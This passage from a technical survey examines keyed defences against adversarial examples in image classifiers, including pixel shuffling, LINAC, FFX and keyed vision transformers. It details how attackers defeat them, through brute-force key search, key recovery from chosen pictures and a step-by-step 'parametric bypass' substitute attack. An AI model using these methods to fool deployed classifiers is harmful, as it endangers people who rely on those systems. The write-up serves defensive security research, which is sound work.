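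Using a proper cipher does not solve the problem. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) built the standard cipher AES out of neural-network layers and added a mechanism to protect it. A few months later, in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) presented a key-recovery attack on the unprotected version and another attack on the protected version that exploits the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

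### Brute force against LINAC

The key was harder to guess for LINAC, which encodes each picture by training a small network on it. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys, and the best gave an accuracy of 57%, compared with over 93% for the true key.

That key's true accuracy was probably lower than its measured accuracy. If every wrong key had a true accuracy of exactly 30%, roughly the mean, the best of 100,000 would still score about 50% by chance in a test with only 100 pictures per key. Rusu and colleagues used the ten best keys to train substitute classifiers, but the adversarial examples made with these substitutes mostly failed against the real classifier.

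An attacker cannot improve a LINAC key in small steps, the method that broke bit flipping, because the key is a 64-bit seed and changing one bit gives completely different starting weights. Trying all 2⁶⁴ seeds would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much work as the experiment, and each guess is slow because the attacker has to encode the test pictures again.

The attacker could search for the starting weights directly, just as the swap search looks for the permutation rather than the seed that generated it. This looks much harder than finding 48 positions, because the small network has roughly 270,000 weights and the order of the pixels is also secret. However, wrong keys still give a mean accuracy of 30%, so they preserve some useful information that might help guide a search. Rusu and colleagues did not try this approach.

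An attacker may also be able to guess the seed if the defender picks it in a predictable way. Rusu and colleagues generated theirs by starting a standard random number generator at 42 and taking the first integer it produced. This is harmless in an experiment that others need to repeat, but programmers often use 42, so a real attacker would try it early.

### When some of the keys leak

Attackers can also get keys without searching, for instance from a careless employee or a badly protected server. Iijima and colleagues tested this in 2024 on their random ensemble of four vision transformers. They ran APGD-CE on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, giving the attacker a different number of keys each time:

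| Keys the attacker has | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.22% |
| One | 95.65% |
| Two | 27.86% |
| All four | 0.26% |

The paper concludes that using several networks also protects against leaks, though only of a single key. This makes sense, because changes made for one keyed network rarely fool another, so the fooled network's output is averaged with those of two or three networks that still give the right answer. An attacker with two keys controls half of the average, or two thirds of it whenever the system leaves out a network whose key hasn't leaked.

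The system needs all four keys for every image, so they will often be on the same machine, and a thief who gets one could well get them all. A leak of just one key may therefore not be the most likely case. Keeping the keys in separate protected chips would make the one-key row more realistic.

If attackers have to search, finding two keys takes only about twice as much work as finding one, since they can score each network separately. Each search would be much harder than at M = 4, though, because these networks use 16 × 16 blocks, which have 768 values and allow almost 300,000 swaps per round. Iijima and colleagues did not test such a search.

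### Replacing a key

A defender whose key leaks has to train a new network. This takes another 200 passes through the training images for the ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, and 1,000 passes with a much larger network for the LINAC classifier. The keyed vision transformers for ImageNet would need another 15 hours of fine-tuning.

An ensemble makes this somewhat easier, because the defender only has to retrain the networks whose keys have leaked while the others keep running. But if all nine keys of the voting ensemble leak, the defender has to retrain all nine networks.

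A new key makes the old one useless, but some of the old adversarial examples will probably still work, since they sometimes transfer between networks with different keys. An attacker who saved them could try them all on the replacement network without the new key or weights.

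## Working around the key with learned substitutes

An attacker who has stolen a keyed network's weights can get useful gradients without finding the key. The key only scrambles images the way they were scrambled during training, and the attacker can train a substitute that does this well enough. Rusu and colleagues introduced this attack in 2022 and called it parametric bypass approximation.

### Training a replacement for the secret step

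The attack has four steps:

1. Freeze the stolen network f, so that its weights cannot change.
2. Put a new layer h in front of it, with adjustable weights ψ.
3. Feed ordinary, unscrambled training pictures through the pair and adjust ψ until the pair labels them correctly.
4. Run PGD, or any other attack, on the pair. Send the resulting pictures to the real system.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the ψ that minimises

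E[ L( f(h_ψ(x)), y ) ]

where E is the average over the training pictures x and their labels y, and L is the usual training loss. The thief already has everything in this formula. The network is stolen, the pictures are public, and h is the thief's own invention. Neither the key nor the output of the real system appears anywhere, so the attacker needs no queries. Even Square Attack works this way, because it can send its thousands of queries to the pair on the attacker's own computer.

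The defender trained the network on images scrambled with a fixed key. The attacker works around the key by leaving that network unchanged and training a front layer to take the place of the scrambling.

In the four-pixel example, the stolen network multiplies its four inputs by 4, −1, 2 and −3, and the secret key swaps the last two pixels. The correct weights for the original picture are therefore 4, −1, −3 and 2. The attacker starts with a front layer that changes nothing, and tries two labelled pictures:

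| Picture | Correct label | Score from the pair | Label from the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8) | cat | −1.4 | dog |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2) | dog | 1.6 | cat |

Both answers are wrong. Training corrects the first by raising each pixel's weight in proportion to its brightness, so pixel 4's weight rises most. It corrects the second by lowering the weights, mostly pixel 3's. The two corrections nearly cancel for pixels 1 and 2. Pixel 3's weight falls from 2, and pixel 4's rises from −3. Once each has moved by a little over 3, all four weights have the right sign. The attacker can then compute the same successful step as someone with the key, without considering that the key might be a swap.

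### Why a fixed permutation is easy to replace

Rusu and colleagues used a simple front layer against pixel shuffling in 4 × 4 blocks. The layer multiplies the 48 values in each block by a matrix W, which starts as the identity. The shuffle is itself multiplication by a permutation matrix P, so the layer can reproduce it exactly when W = P. If training finds this setting, the layer and the classifier together compute the same function as the defended system.

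W has only 48 × 48 = 2,304 entries, and the same matrix applies to all 64 blocks of every CIFAR-10 picture, so the 50,000 training pictures supply 3.2 million blocks for fitting it. The attacker can fit W without searching through the about 10⁶¹ possible keys.

The earlier swap search failed against shuffling, perhaps partly because a correct swap might not change the measured accuracy. Bypass training passes through settings that are not permutations, such as sending 60% of a value to one position and 40% to another. Tiny changes to these settings change the loss, and one backward pass through the frozen network gives the direction of improvement for all 2,304 entries.

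W does not have to equal P exactly either. The attacker's gradient is Wᵀ∇f(Wx), and PGD uses only its signs.

*IDEA* (2024), which is about preventing unauthorised use of models, takes a similar view of pixel shuffling. It argues that anyone can easily reverse-engineer such a fixed one-to-one mapping by watching the model's outputs on a small set of labelled pictures.

### From 96.98% to zero

Rusu and colleagues trained their own, much larger network on shuffled CIFAR-10 pictures, and it labelled 96.98% of clean test pictures correctly. They attacked it with AutoAttack, PGD, Square, and a multi-targeted version of PGD that tries many wrong labels. In the last column below, a picture counts as correct only if the network gets it right under all four attacks. The budget is 8/255:

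| Where the attacker made the pictures | AutoAttack | PGD | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary network | 85.78% | 69.17% | 60.65% |
| A network adversarially trained against changes of up to 8/255 per value | 69.09% | 39.05% | 30.61% |
| A network adversarially trained against changes of limited Euclidean length | 73.86% | 31.19% | 21.17% |
| The bypass | 0.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The first three rows are transfer attacks, made on networks unrelated to the key. Shuffling looked fairly strong against pictures made on an ordinary network and much weaker against pictures made on adversarially trained ones. The source network in the third row is available online, so an attacker could use it to fool the classifier on about 78% of the pictures it normally gets right, without stolen weights, the key or any queries. That figure allows the attacker to try all four attacks on each picture.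 The best single attack, multi-targeted PGD, left 27.72% accuracy.

Shuffling looked strongest when the researchers limited the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5, less than a third of the length possible when every value can change by up to 8/255. Under this limit, the best transfer attack left the classifier with 69.00% accuracy. The bypass again reduced accuracy to 0.00%, and Rusu and colleagues call it the only known valid attack on this defence that succeeds completely.

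Fitting the bypass took 300 passes through the training images, whereas training the classifier took 1,000. If the thief can also steal the new weights, a defender who changes the key after a theft and retrains the classifier therefore does more work than the thief does to fit a new bypass.

Because of this result, a defender has to protect the model's weights as well as the key. Storing the key in a secure chip does little good if the weights are in ordinary memory. Taran and colleagues assumed in their 2018 proposal that hardware would hide everything inside the system, and block-wise shuffling now seems to need the same assumption.

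The nine-network voting ensemble from 2020 should be easier to bypass than a single network with 4 × 4 blocks. Eight of its networks use 2 × 2 blocks, so each bypass matrix has only 144 entries, and a thief could fit one per network and then run a gradient attack on the networks' average output. Larger blocks make the fitting harder, because the matrix grows and each picture supplies fewer examples. With 16 × 16 blocks, the matrix has 589,824 entries and a CIFAR-10 picture supplies only four examples. If the key permuted the whole picture, the matrix would have more than nine million entries and each picture would supply only one example. These are estimates based on the size of the problem, since Rusu and colleagues ran the attack only on 4 × 4 blocks.

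### Flipping, FFX and diversified aggregation

The bypass needs little change to handle bit flipping. Flipping a value on the 0–1 scale turns x into 1 − x, which a matrix with an added constant for each position can reproduce exactly. FFX encryption is a lookup table, which no matrix can reproduce, so the attacker would need a more flexible front layer. That layer, too, would only have to approximate the encryption well enough for the network to classify its output.

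Ali, Mohammed and Ahmad (2022; not the Ali and colleagues who tested random cropping in 2025) attacked all three block-wise transformations at M = 4, reducing accuracy to 7.45% for shuffling, 4.20% for flipping and 9.45% for FFX. They also cut the accuracy of key-based diversified aggregation, the Geneva group's system of several networks with keyed sign changes, by 25.30%. The Geneva group had written in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* that a shared key prevents an attacker from creating "various bypass systems".

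The FFX figure is the most informative of the four. AprilPyone and Kiya's own attacks had little effect on FFX, and their query tests under the correct key did not include it. The figure shows that FFX is not the exception the 2020 results suggested, whatever access the attacker has. The implications for a real deployment depend on that access. If the attacker can query the model under the correct key, the figure fills the gap in the November 2020 tests. If the attacker has only the stolen weights, it extends the result for shuffling to a nonlinear transformation.

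Diversified aggregation's loss of 25.30% is serious, but much smaller than the losses of the single keyed networks. We cannot tell from this figure whether the sign changes or the use of several networks explains the smaller loss.

### Attacks on LINAC

LINAC, the defence that fits a small network to each picture and classifies that network's activations, comes from the same paper as the bypass. Rusu and colleagues tried hard to break it and report the results in detail. Under their threat model, the attacker has the weights, the algorithm and the training data, but no output computed under the correct key. They trained two kinds of substitute under these conditions.

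The first kind of substitute was a set of ten complete LINAC classifiers, trained with the ten best keys from the brute-force search. Adversarial images made using any one of them left LINAC's accuracy at about 82%, and trying the images from all ten lowered it to 75.64%. Spending ten times as much computation on these attacks reduced accuracy only modestly.

The second kind uses the final layer of LINAC's small networks in place of the hidden one. The final layer outputs the picture's colours, so the transformation becomes a slightly blurred copy of the picture, and the attacker can treat it as the identity on the backward pass, as in BPDA. Classifiers trained on these copies have useful gradients. Attacks using one such classifier reduced LINAC's accuracy to between 62% and 65%, and attacks using ten reduced it to 51.17%.

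They also tried transfer from networks without LINAC, and then the bypass. The bypass layer was a single convolution that turns three colours into 256 channels, with about 7,200 adjustable numbers. LINAC's accuracy on clean pictures was 93.08%, and with a budget of 8/255 it fell as follows:

| Where the attacker made the pictures | PGD | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary network | 85.99% | 81.91% |
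| Ten LINAC networks with other keys | 87.32% | 75.64% |
| Adversarially trained, limit per value | 60.97% | 54.97% |
| Ten reconstruction-based networks | 56.00% | 51.17% |
| Adversarially trained, limited Euclidean length | 44.06% | 39.20% |
| All 23 networks above | 41.22% | 37.04% |
| The bypass | 44.05% | 35.32% |

Rusu and colleagues conclude that the bypass is the most effective and efficient attack that does not use the key, but its advantage is small. Under PGD alone, the bypass reduced accuracy to 44.05%, and a single adversarially trained network, which an attacker can use without stealing anything, reduced it to 44.06%. The bypass does better when Square or multi-targeted PGD generates the images, and when the Euclidean length of the change is limited to 0.5. In that setting, all 23 networks together reduced accuracy to 68.41% and the bypass to 61.23%.

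The scoring in the last column also strongly favours the attacker. For the 23 networks, it counts a picture as lost if any of 92 combinations of network and attack succeeds, but an attacker who cannot query the real system does not know which of the 92 altered pictures to send. The PGD column is more realistic for an attacker with only one attempt.

However, 35.32% is only an upper bound on LINAC's robust accuracy. Pooling the bypass with the 23 networks, or using a better bypass, could lower the figure.

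### Why the LINAC bypass is only partly right

On clean test pictures, the frozen LINAC classifier scored 95.35% with the bypass layer, compared with 93.08% with the real key. PGD cut the accuracy of this combination to 0%. The classifier therefore adds no inherent robustness, as Rusu and colleagues say. Any protection LINAC offers comes from the difficulty of working out which small changes to a picture will survive the encoding.

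The bypass matches LINAC's labels, although its single convolution cannot reproduce 320 rounds of fitting a small network. Training only requires the convolution to produce activations that the classifier labels correctly. Many different front layers can do this for ordinary pictures and still lead to different labels for pictures near the boundary between two classes, where adversarial examples lie.

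Rusu and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries around five test pictures. The real LINAC system's boundaries looked rougher than those of other networks. The bypass had much smoother boundaries, sometimes closer to the picture than the real ones and sometimes farther away. Rusu and colleagues suggest that this mismatch explains why LINAC often withstands the attack. Five pictures are not many, but the explanation fits the numbers. A front layer that gets the labels right can also match shuffling exactly, because the permutation is among its possible settings, but it cannot match LINAC's transformation exactly.

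A defender can buy a little more protection by making the encoding cruder. Rusu and colleagues varied how long the small networks train, and tested each version with PGD pictures from the network adversarially trained for Euclidean length:

| Passes through the picture | Clean accuracy | Changes up to 8/255 | Euclidean length up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.74% | 49.01% | 70.65% |
| 10 | 93.08% | 44.06% | 74.19% |
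| 20 | 95.41% | 38.56% | 76.28% |
| 50 | 95.87% | 35.90% | 78.06% |

At 8/255, longer training raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. The last column rises with clean accuracy, staying at about 80% of it in every row, so the encoding makes hardly any difference there.

LINAC did better than several defences that transform pictures without a key. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 0.00% for two defences that filter pictures by principal component analysis, and to 0.61% and 2.26% for two that use JPEG compression. The attackers in those tests knew everything about the defences, because there was no key to withhold. Against attackers who know everything about them, the best adversarially trained networks still classify more than 70% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at this budget, twice as many as LINAC does while its key is secret.

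### How the 2020 tests missed the bypass

In 2020, AprilPyone and Kiya tried adaptive attacks that used guessed keys, searches for the key and averages over 30 keys. In their transfer test, the attacker trained a substitute network with a different key and made adversarial examples on it. These examples succeeded on 5.07% of pictures for shuffling, 1.49% for flipping and 6.41% for FFX.

Their threat model gave the attacker the stolen weights, the training data and the ability to compute gradients. None of the attacks used all three to improve the attacker's version of the secret step:

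| Attack | Uses the stolen weights | Learns from labelled pictures | Uses gradients to learn the secret step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with a guessed key | Yes | No | No |
| Averaging over 30 keys | Yes | No | No |
| Swap search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Substitute with another key | No | Yes | No |
| Bypass | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The transfer test is the oddest of these, because the attacker had the real network but trained a different one. A network trained under another key makes different mistakes, and the defence relies on that difference.

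In the published version of the same paper, AprilPyone and Kiya say that their defence "obfuscates gradients in the absence of the secret key", unlike obfuscating defences that others had already defeated. The key rules out attacks that need the true forward pass, but the bypass uses a learned one instead.

This kind of gap is common. In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though their designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. It found that such evaluations are typically incomplete. If five attacks fail in related ways, that is weak evidence that a sixth attack that works differently will also fail.

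The choice of source network also matters in a transfer test. The 5.07% figure comes from one substitute under one other key. Rusu and colleagues' transfer from a public, adversarially trained network succeeded about fifteen times as often against the same kind of shuffling, though they attacked a different classifier and combined several attacks. An adversarially trained network is probably a good source because small, arbitrary changes don't fool it, so the changes that do must alter something other networks also rely on.

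AutoAttack is an excellent test when the attacker has the real gradients, but it can be a poor test of transfer. In the shuffling results, AutoAttack pictures from the best source network left 73.86% accuracy, while PGD pictures from the same network left 31.19%. This is probably because AutoAttack stops working on a picture once it fools the source network, so the picture may only just cross that network's decision boundary, whereas PGD keeps altering the picture after that point. A keyed defence that scores well against transferred AutoAttack pictures may therefore be much weaker than its score suggests. The evaluations of both later designs below relied on that test.

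### Multiple encrypted patch embeddings

*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) responds to Rusu and colleagues' result with a new design. It uses a ConvMixer, a public ImageNet network that splits pictures into patches as a vision transformer does. The defender retrains only the first and last layers on shuffled pictures, and repeats this for five keys to get five pairs of secret layers. For each query, the system picks one key at random and uses the matching pair.

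The paper also assumes that the attacker no longer has the first and last layers, but still has the frozen body, the training data and the algorithm. The bypass needs the stolen classifier, so this assumption rules it out, and the paper does not test it.

Keeping the layers secret is much harder than keeping a key secret. Each pair of layers contains roughly 880,000 of the network's approximately 21 million numbers, and all of them must be available whenever the system classifies a picture. If a thief can copy the rest of the weights, it is not obvious what would prevent the thief from copying these too.

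The key should be easy to bypass because the blocks and patches are both 7 pixels wide. A new first layer with its rows reordered can therefore absorb the shuffle exactly, as in a vision transformer, and the attacker has to learn only one matrix per key. This conclusion comes from the algebra, not from an experiment.

The tests in the paper used AutoAttack on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255:

| Keys | Clean accuracy | Pictures from the public network | Pictures from a copy with a guessed key |
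|---|---|---|---|
| One | 71.98% | 64.74% | 70.65% |
| Three | 71.43% | 64.75% | 70.05% |
| Five | 71.55% | 64.74% | 70.05% |

The public network was 80.15% accurate on clean pictures and 0.00% accurate under attack. The attacker who knew about the defence did worse than the one who ignored it, which suggests that copying the defence with a guessed key is a poor way to use that knowledge.

A second attack was somewhat more successful. The attacker trained several pairs of layers under their own keys and averaged the gradients. Against the five-key system, this succeeded on 8.46% of pictures with one pair, 10.93% with three and 14.77% with five, the most pairs tested.

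In the paper's scenario, an online service applies the key for its users, some of whom may be hostile. The most direct threat is that hostile users can query the system under the correct keys. The reported attacks do not cover this threat because they all ran on the attacker's own substitutes.

### Keyed models built on a pre-trained transformer

Later in 2023, MaungMaung and colleagues instead used separately keyed vision transformers for phones and cars. On adversarial images made with the public, unkeyed transformer, the fully fine-tuned models and the LoRA models all kept between 78% and 79% accuracy. Only the test described earlier, which used a copy fine-tuned under a guessed key, exposed the weakness of the LoRA models.

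The LoRA result shows that an attacker can make a good substitute without stealing any weights, using only the public starting model, public pictures and a random key.

The attacker lacks the target's weights in both tests, although the proposal is about devices in the attacker's hands, where the bypass is the obvious attack. Blocks of 4, 8 and 16 pixels all fit inside the transformer's 16-pixel patches, so a new patch embedding can incorporate the shuffle exactly. That layer has 589,824 weights, under 1% of the model. MaungMaung and colleagues did not test the bypass, and they list patch attacks and changes without a fixed size limit as future work.

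In theory, the random ensemble of vision transformers by Iijima and colleagues has the same weakness. An attacker who stole all four networks could train a new patch embedding for each and run PGD on the average. Random selection would not help much, because the attacker could calculate every possible average offline.

### Secrets under test in 2026

*SpanKey* (2026) describes a way to control access to a network by injecting a signal, built from a secret matrix, at chosen layers. It is not a defence against adversarial examples, but it considers the same attacker, who has the weights and perhaps some labelled pictures but not the secret. *SpanKey* acknowledges that this attacker can feasibly work around the key, and it disclaims any cryptographic guarantee. It also assumes a limit on queries, because an attacker with unlimited queries could estimate the space in which the secret lies.

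*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a secret list of bits to help detect adversarial images. Its adaptive attacker knows the classifier, the feature extractors and the algorithm, but not the bits. The attacker assumes that each bit is 1 with some probability, considers several values for that probability, and plans the attack against the resulting mixture of possible secrets.

That test reasonably models an attacker who can only guess the secret bits. But it is close to averaging over random keys, which fooled pixel shuffling on 1.70% of pictures in 2020. The bypass later fooled it on all of them. A harder test would let the attacker replace the secret bits with adjustable numbers and train those numbers until the detector accepts ordinary pictures.

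## What cryptography can and cannot guarantee here

Keyed defences use permutations, secret seeds and even a working cipher from cryptography, but attackers can defeat most of them by training a substitute model or making a few thousand queries. Rusu and colleagues conclude that using cryptographic principles in a design is not enough to prevent efficient attacks. The main reason is that a classifier needs its input to keep the structure that a cipher is designed to hide.

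### Why a network cannot learn from a secure cipher

Cryptographers judge a cipher's security by a game in which the attacker can request the encryption of any messages they like. The attacker then submits two messages, receives the encryption of one, and must say which one was encrypted. The cipher is secure if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than guessing. A secure cipher has to add fresh randomness to every encryption, because otherwise the attacker could request the encryptions of both messages in advance and compare them with the one they receive.

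An attacker who can choose a picture and see its scrambled version can quickly recover the key of a block-wise transformation. An all-black picture reveals the whole bit-flipping key, because the flipped values change from 0 to 255. For shuffling in 4 × 4 blocks, one block with 48 different values shows where each value goes. The key therefore stays secret only as long as no outsider sees the scrambled picture.

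A defender cannot fix this by switching to a secure cipher. Suppose a network could label encrypted pictures accurately. An attacker could then submit a cat and a dog, run the network on the ciphertext that came back, and win the game. So if a network can learn from a keyed transformation, that transformation is not secure in the cipher's sense. (Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, is no exception, because the answer comes out encrypted too. It also computes the same function as before, adversarial examples included.)

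This argument means that a designer can't rely on a cipher's security proof and has to test the whole system. It doesn't prove that every keyed classifier can be broken, since telling cats from dogs is easier than finding a small change that makes the classifier mistake one for the other.

A classifier also has to give similar answers to similar pictures, because two photographs of the same cat never match exactly. A small change to a picture usually moves the scores a little, and query attacks use those small movements to guide their search. A good cipher doesn't provide this guidance, because changing one bit of the message changes the ciphertext beyond recognition. Stronger scrambling would hide more of the classifier's behaviour, but it reduces accuracy.

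### What FFX does and does not protect

FFX is a real cipher, but the keyed defence uses it as a fixed lookup table for pixel values, so the same brightness always gets the same code. This is a known mistake in image encryption, because identical parts of a picture get identical codes and outlines remain visible. Here the designers need that leftover structure so that the network can learn from it.

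At M = 4, a CIFAR-10 picture contains 64 × 24 = 1,536 encrypted values, so anyone who saw the encrypted output for one well-chosen picture could read off all 256 entries of the table. If the output stays hidden, FFX only prevents outsiders from predicting how a value such as 120 will be encrypted. An attacker who queries the model doesn't need to predict this, because the provider encrypts each submitted picture.

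### A problem where adversarial examples are hard to find

Cryptography can protect a classifier if the designer also chooses the data. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, built learning problems in which small adversarial changes exist but no attacker can find them in a feasible amount of time. They used digital signatures, which a signer creates with a private key and anyone can check with a public one. Forging a signature is possible in principle, by trying every string of bits, but would take far too long.

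The construction starts with any classifier h that small changes can fool:

1. Take an input x with its label y.
2. Generate a new pair of keys and sign x with the private one.
3. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code, which adds so much redundancy that the key can still be read after many of its bits have changed.
4. Join x, the signature and the encoded public key into one longer input, still with the label y.
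5. To classify such an input, decode the public key and check the signature. If it is valid, return h(x), and otherwise reject the input as tampered with.

The attacker's budget is the number of bits they may change. Changing only the signature achieves nothing, because the correct label stays the same. Changing x requires a new valid signature, which the attacker cannot forge. The attacker could sign the altered x with a key of their own, but would then have to replace the encoded public key, which takes more changes than the budget allows.

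Suppose a signature has 512 bits, the encoded key survives 10,000 changed bits, and 20 changed bits in x are enough to fool h. An attacker with unlimited computing power needs at most 532 changes, 20 for x and 512 for the forged signature. An attacker with realistic computing power fails even with 10,000 changes. The classifier h still mislabels some unaltered inputs.

The classifier contains no secret, and nobody needs the private key after the data has been signed, so neither queries nor stolen weights help the attacker. No keyed image classifier has this property.

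Some systems, such as a car reading a traffic sign, have to classify an input even if it looks suspicious. Garg and colleagues give another construction for these systems, in which the signature determines the label. Inputs of class 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, inputs of class 0 carry many copies of an invalid one, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker therefore has to spoil every copy to turn a 1 into a 0, or forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1. Attackers with realistic computing power almost never succeed, while one with unlimited computing power can fool the classifier on every input of class 0, which is half of all inputs. The construction is a classification problem made up for the proof, and it can't be used to protect an existing classifier.

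### Does the hardness assumption still stand?

Signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Garg and colleagues also want very short signatures, so that an attacker with unlimited computing power needs few changes. They therefore assume one-way functions that are exponentially hard to invert. Nobody has proved that either kind of one-way function exists.

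In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed within about a month. This is less of a problem for Garg and colleagues than the similar name suggests. The hypothesis concerned the worst-case time needed to solve logic formulas (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*), whereas one-way functions must be hard to invert on typical inputs, and the hypothesis never implied that they exist.

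The refutation does rule out some candidates. Inverting a function can be rewritten as a logic formula with roughly one variable for each step of the computation. If computing a function of n bits takes a number of steps proportional to n, the new algorithms invert it in less than exponential time. If it takes n² steps, the formula has about n² variables, and an algorithm only slightly faster than exponential in n² may not help.

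The construction would also work under the weaker assumption that one-way functions of ordinary hardness exist. Signatures would then be longer, but the designer could compensate by lengthening the encoded public key, which raises the number of changes a realistic attacker needs. The gap between the two kinds of attacker would be smaller but would remain.

Signatures face no practical threat either. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables.

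If someone proved that P equals NP, every signature scheme would be breakable and the guarantee would fail. Such a proof would also rule out any other way of making realistic attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones. Garg and colleagues prove that if such a gap exists for some classifier, then some problems in NP are hard even on average, provided that inputs can be generated and distances checked efficiently. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the refutation does not show that P equals NP. The assumption therefore still stands in late 2026, though it remains unproven, as it was in 2019.

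### Why this does not protect photographs

The construction depends on a signature check that treats two nearly identical inputs completely differently. This doesn't work for photographs, because saving a signed picture as a smaller JPEG changes its bits and makes the signature invalid, even though the picture still shows the same cat.

A camera could sign its pictures, and the classifier could reject any picture without a valid signature. This would catch changes made to the file afterwards. But if an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign, the camera photographs the sticker and signs the result.

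An attacker who ignores the budget can also generate their own keys, sign an adversarial picture and submit the package as a new input. The proof only covers changes to an existing input, so it doesn't rule this out. Using one fixed public key for each camera would prevent it, but the system would then accept only pictures from approved cameras.

Garg and colleagues left open whether computational hardness can protect natural problems such as image classification. In 2022, Rusu and colleagues found the theoretical argument convincing but still called the question open.

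### How many queries must an attack use?

Limiting queries would be a sound defence if every successful attack needed many of them. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) defines mathematically how many an attack needs. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm and the kind of data, but not the training examples or the random choices made in training. It asks q yes-or-no questions about the classifier's labels, then produces a rule for altering any picture. The query complexity is the smallest q that lets the attacker, with 99% probability, produce a rule that causes at least half the highest possible error.

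Their main theorem comes from counting. With q yes-or-no answers there are at most 2^q different sets of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Let s be the largest share of possible classifiers that any single rule defeats, and κ the probability of failure that the attacker accepts. Then

q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ) / s )

If the best rule defeats one possible classifier in a million, the attacker needs about 20 queries.

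A large number of possible secret keys doesn't guarantee that an attack needs many queries. If the attacker knows everything except a key of k bits, a rule made for one particular key works at least whenever the defender has picked that key. So s is at least 1/2^k, and the theorem can never guarantee more than k queries, which is 64 for LINAC, about 45 for bit flipping at M = 4 and about 203 for shuffling. The true number may be higher, and the defender's unknown starting weights add some uncertainty.

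Głuch and Urbanke show how much depends on the type of classifier:

- A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the most similar training example. On a simple two-dimensional problem, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples, because mistakes in one region reveal nothing about mistakes in another.
- A straight-line classifier on the same problem falls to two binary searches, however many examples it was trained on. Each search finds one point on the line, and two points determine it.
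- For a small network that separates two spheres in d dimensions, they prove in a simplified model that the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to d. They expect about d² to be enough.

A keyed classifier is more like the straight line, because it applies the same key to every block of every picture. What an attacker learns from one block may therefore help with all the others.

They also describe a defence that adds randomness to any classifier and is guaranteed to hold for a number of queries proportional to ε / (√d × ε′), where ε is the distance between the classes and ε′ is the attacker's budget. A CIFAR-10 picture has d = 3,072, so √d is about 55. Ignoring constants, a guarantee for even 1,000 queries would require the attacker's budget to be about 55,000 times smaller than the distance between the classes.

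*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), which is about language models, proves that the minimum number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the information in each answer. A label chosen from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so recovering a shuffling key would take at least 62 labels. This supports hiding the scores, but 62 is a very low minimum, and an attacker doesn't need the key.

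*The Cost of Compression* (2025) studies sketches, which are short summaries of long lists of numbers. It proves that an attacker who sees only a system's answers can defeat the standard way of estimating a list's length as a vector. The attack uses a number of queries proportional to the square of the sketch's size. Like NATTACK, it adds up many small random changes that each push the answer the same way. The paper suggests that this weakness is inherent in compressing data, and that giving up some accuracy can partly reduce it. Classifiers also compress data, reducing thousands of pixel values to one label, but the proof does not cover them.

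Existing attacks on image classifiers need few queries. *ADBA* (2024) presents label-only attacks that averaged fewer than 800 queries, with medians below 400, on six networks. One version succeeded on more than 99.3% of images on every network. No one has proved whether a keyed classifier could force attackers to make millions of queries.

### What hiding the defence is worth

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the value of a much smaller secret, namely whether a model has been defended at all. They ran nine transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 181 models in total. Attackers did better when their own model matched the target, defended against defended or ordinary against ordinary. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the targets' average error rates were:

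| Attacker's own model | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces a defended model, the attacker uses a defended one too, and the error is 36.41%. If the defender keeps the choice secret and uses an ordinary model 21.53% of the time, the attacker can cause an error of at most 36.07%. Secrecy therefore lowers the error by 0.34 percentage points here. Some of that reduction comes from the ordinary models making fewer mistakes on clean images (24.22%, against 28.34% for the defended models) rather than from confusing the attacker.

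Openness put the defender at a disadvantage in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When attackers could also choose the best attack, the disadvantage was 0.18 points on ImageNet, and there was none on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues read this as evidence that transparency can harm security, which is true, but the harm is tiny. They also leave out query attacks because they say rate limits can largely stop them, which is optimistic given how few queries such attacks need against ordinary networks. Even with a few queries, an attacker could probably find out whether the model is defended by sending pictures that fool ordinary networks.

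Their more useful finding for keyed defences is that, against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack made on an ordinary network raised the error by 4.61 points, while the best one made on a defended network raised it by 17.19. Transfer from ordinary networks alone is therefore a weak test of a keyed defence.

### A detector with a secret bit for every pixel value

The October 2026 detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* uses a larger secret. It multiplies each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a power of ten and rounds the result to a neighbouring prime number. A secret bit for each position determines whether the value is rounded down or up. With a factor of 100, for example, 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41.

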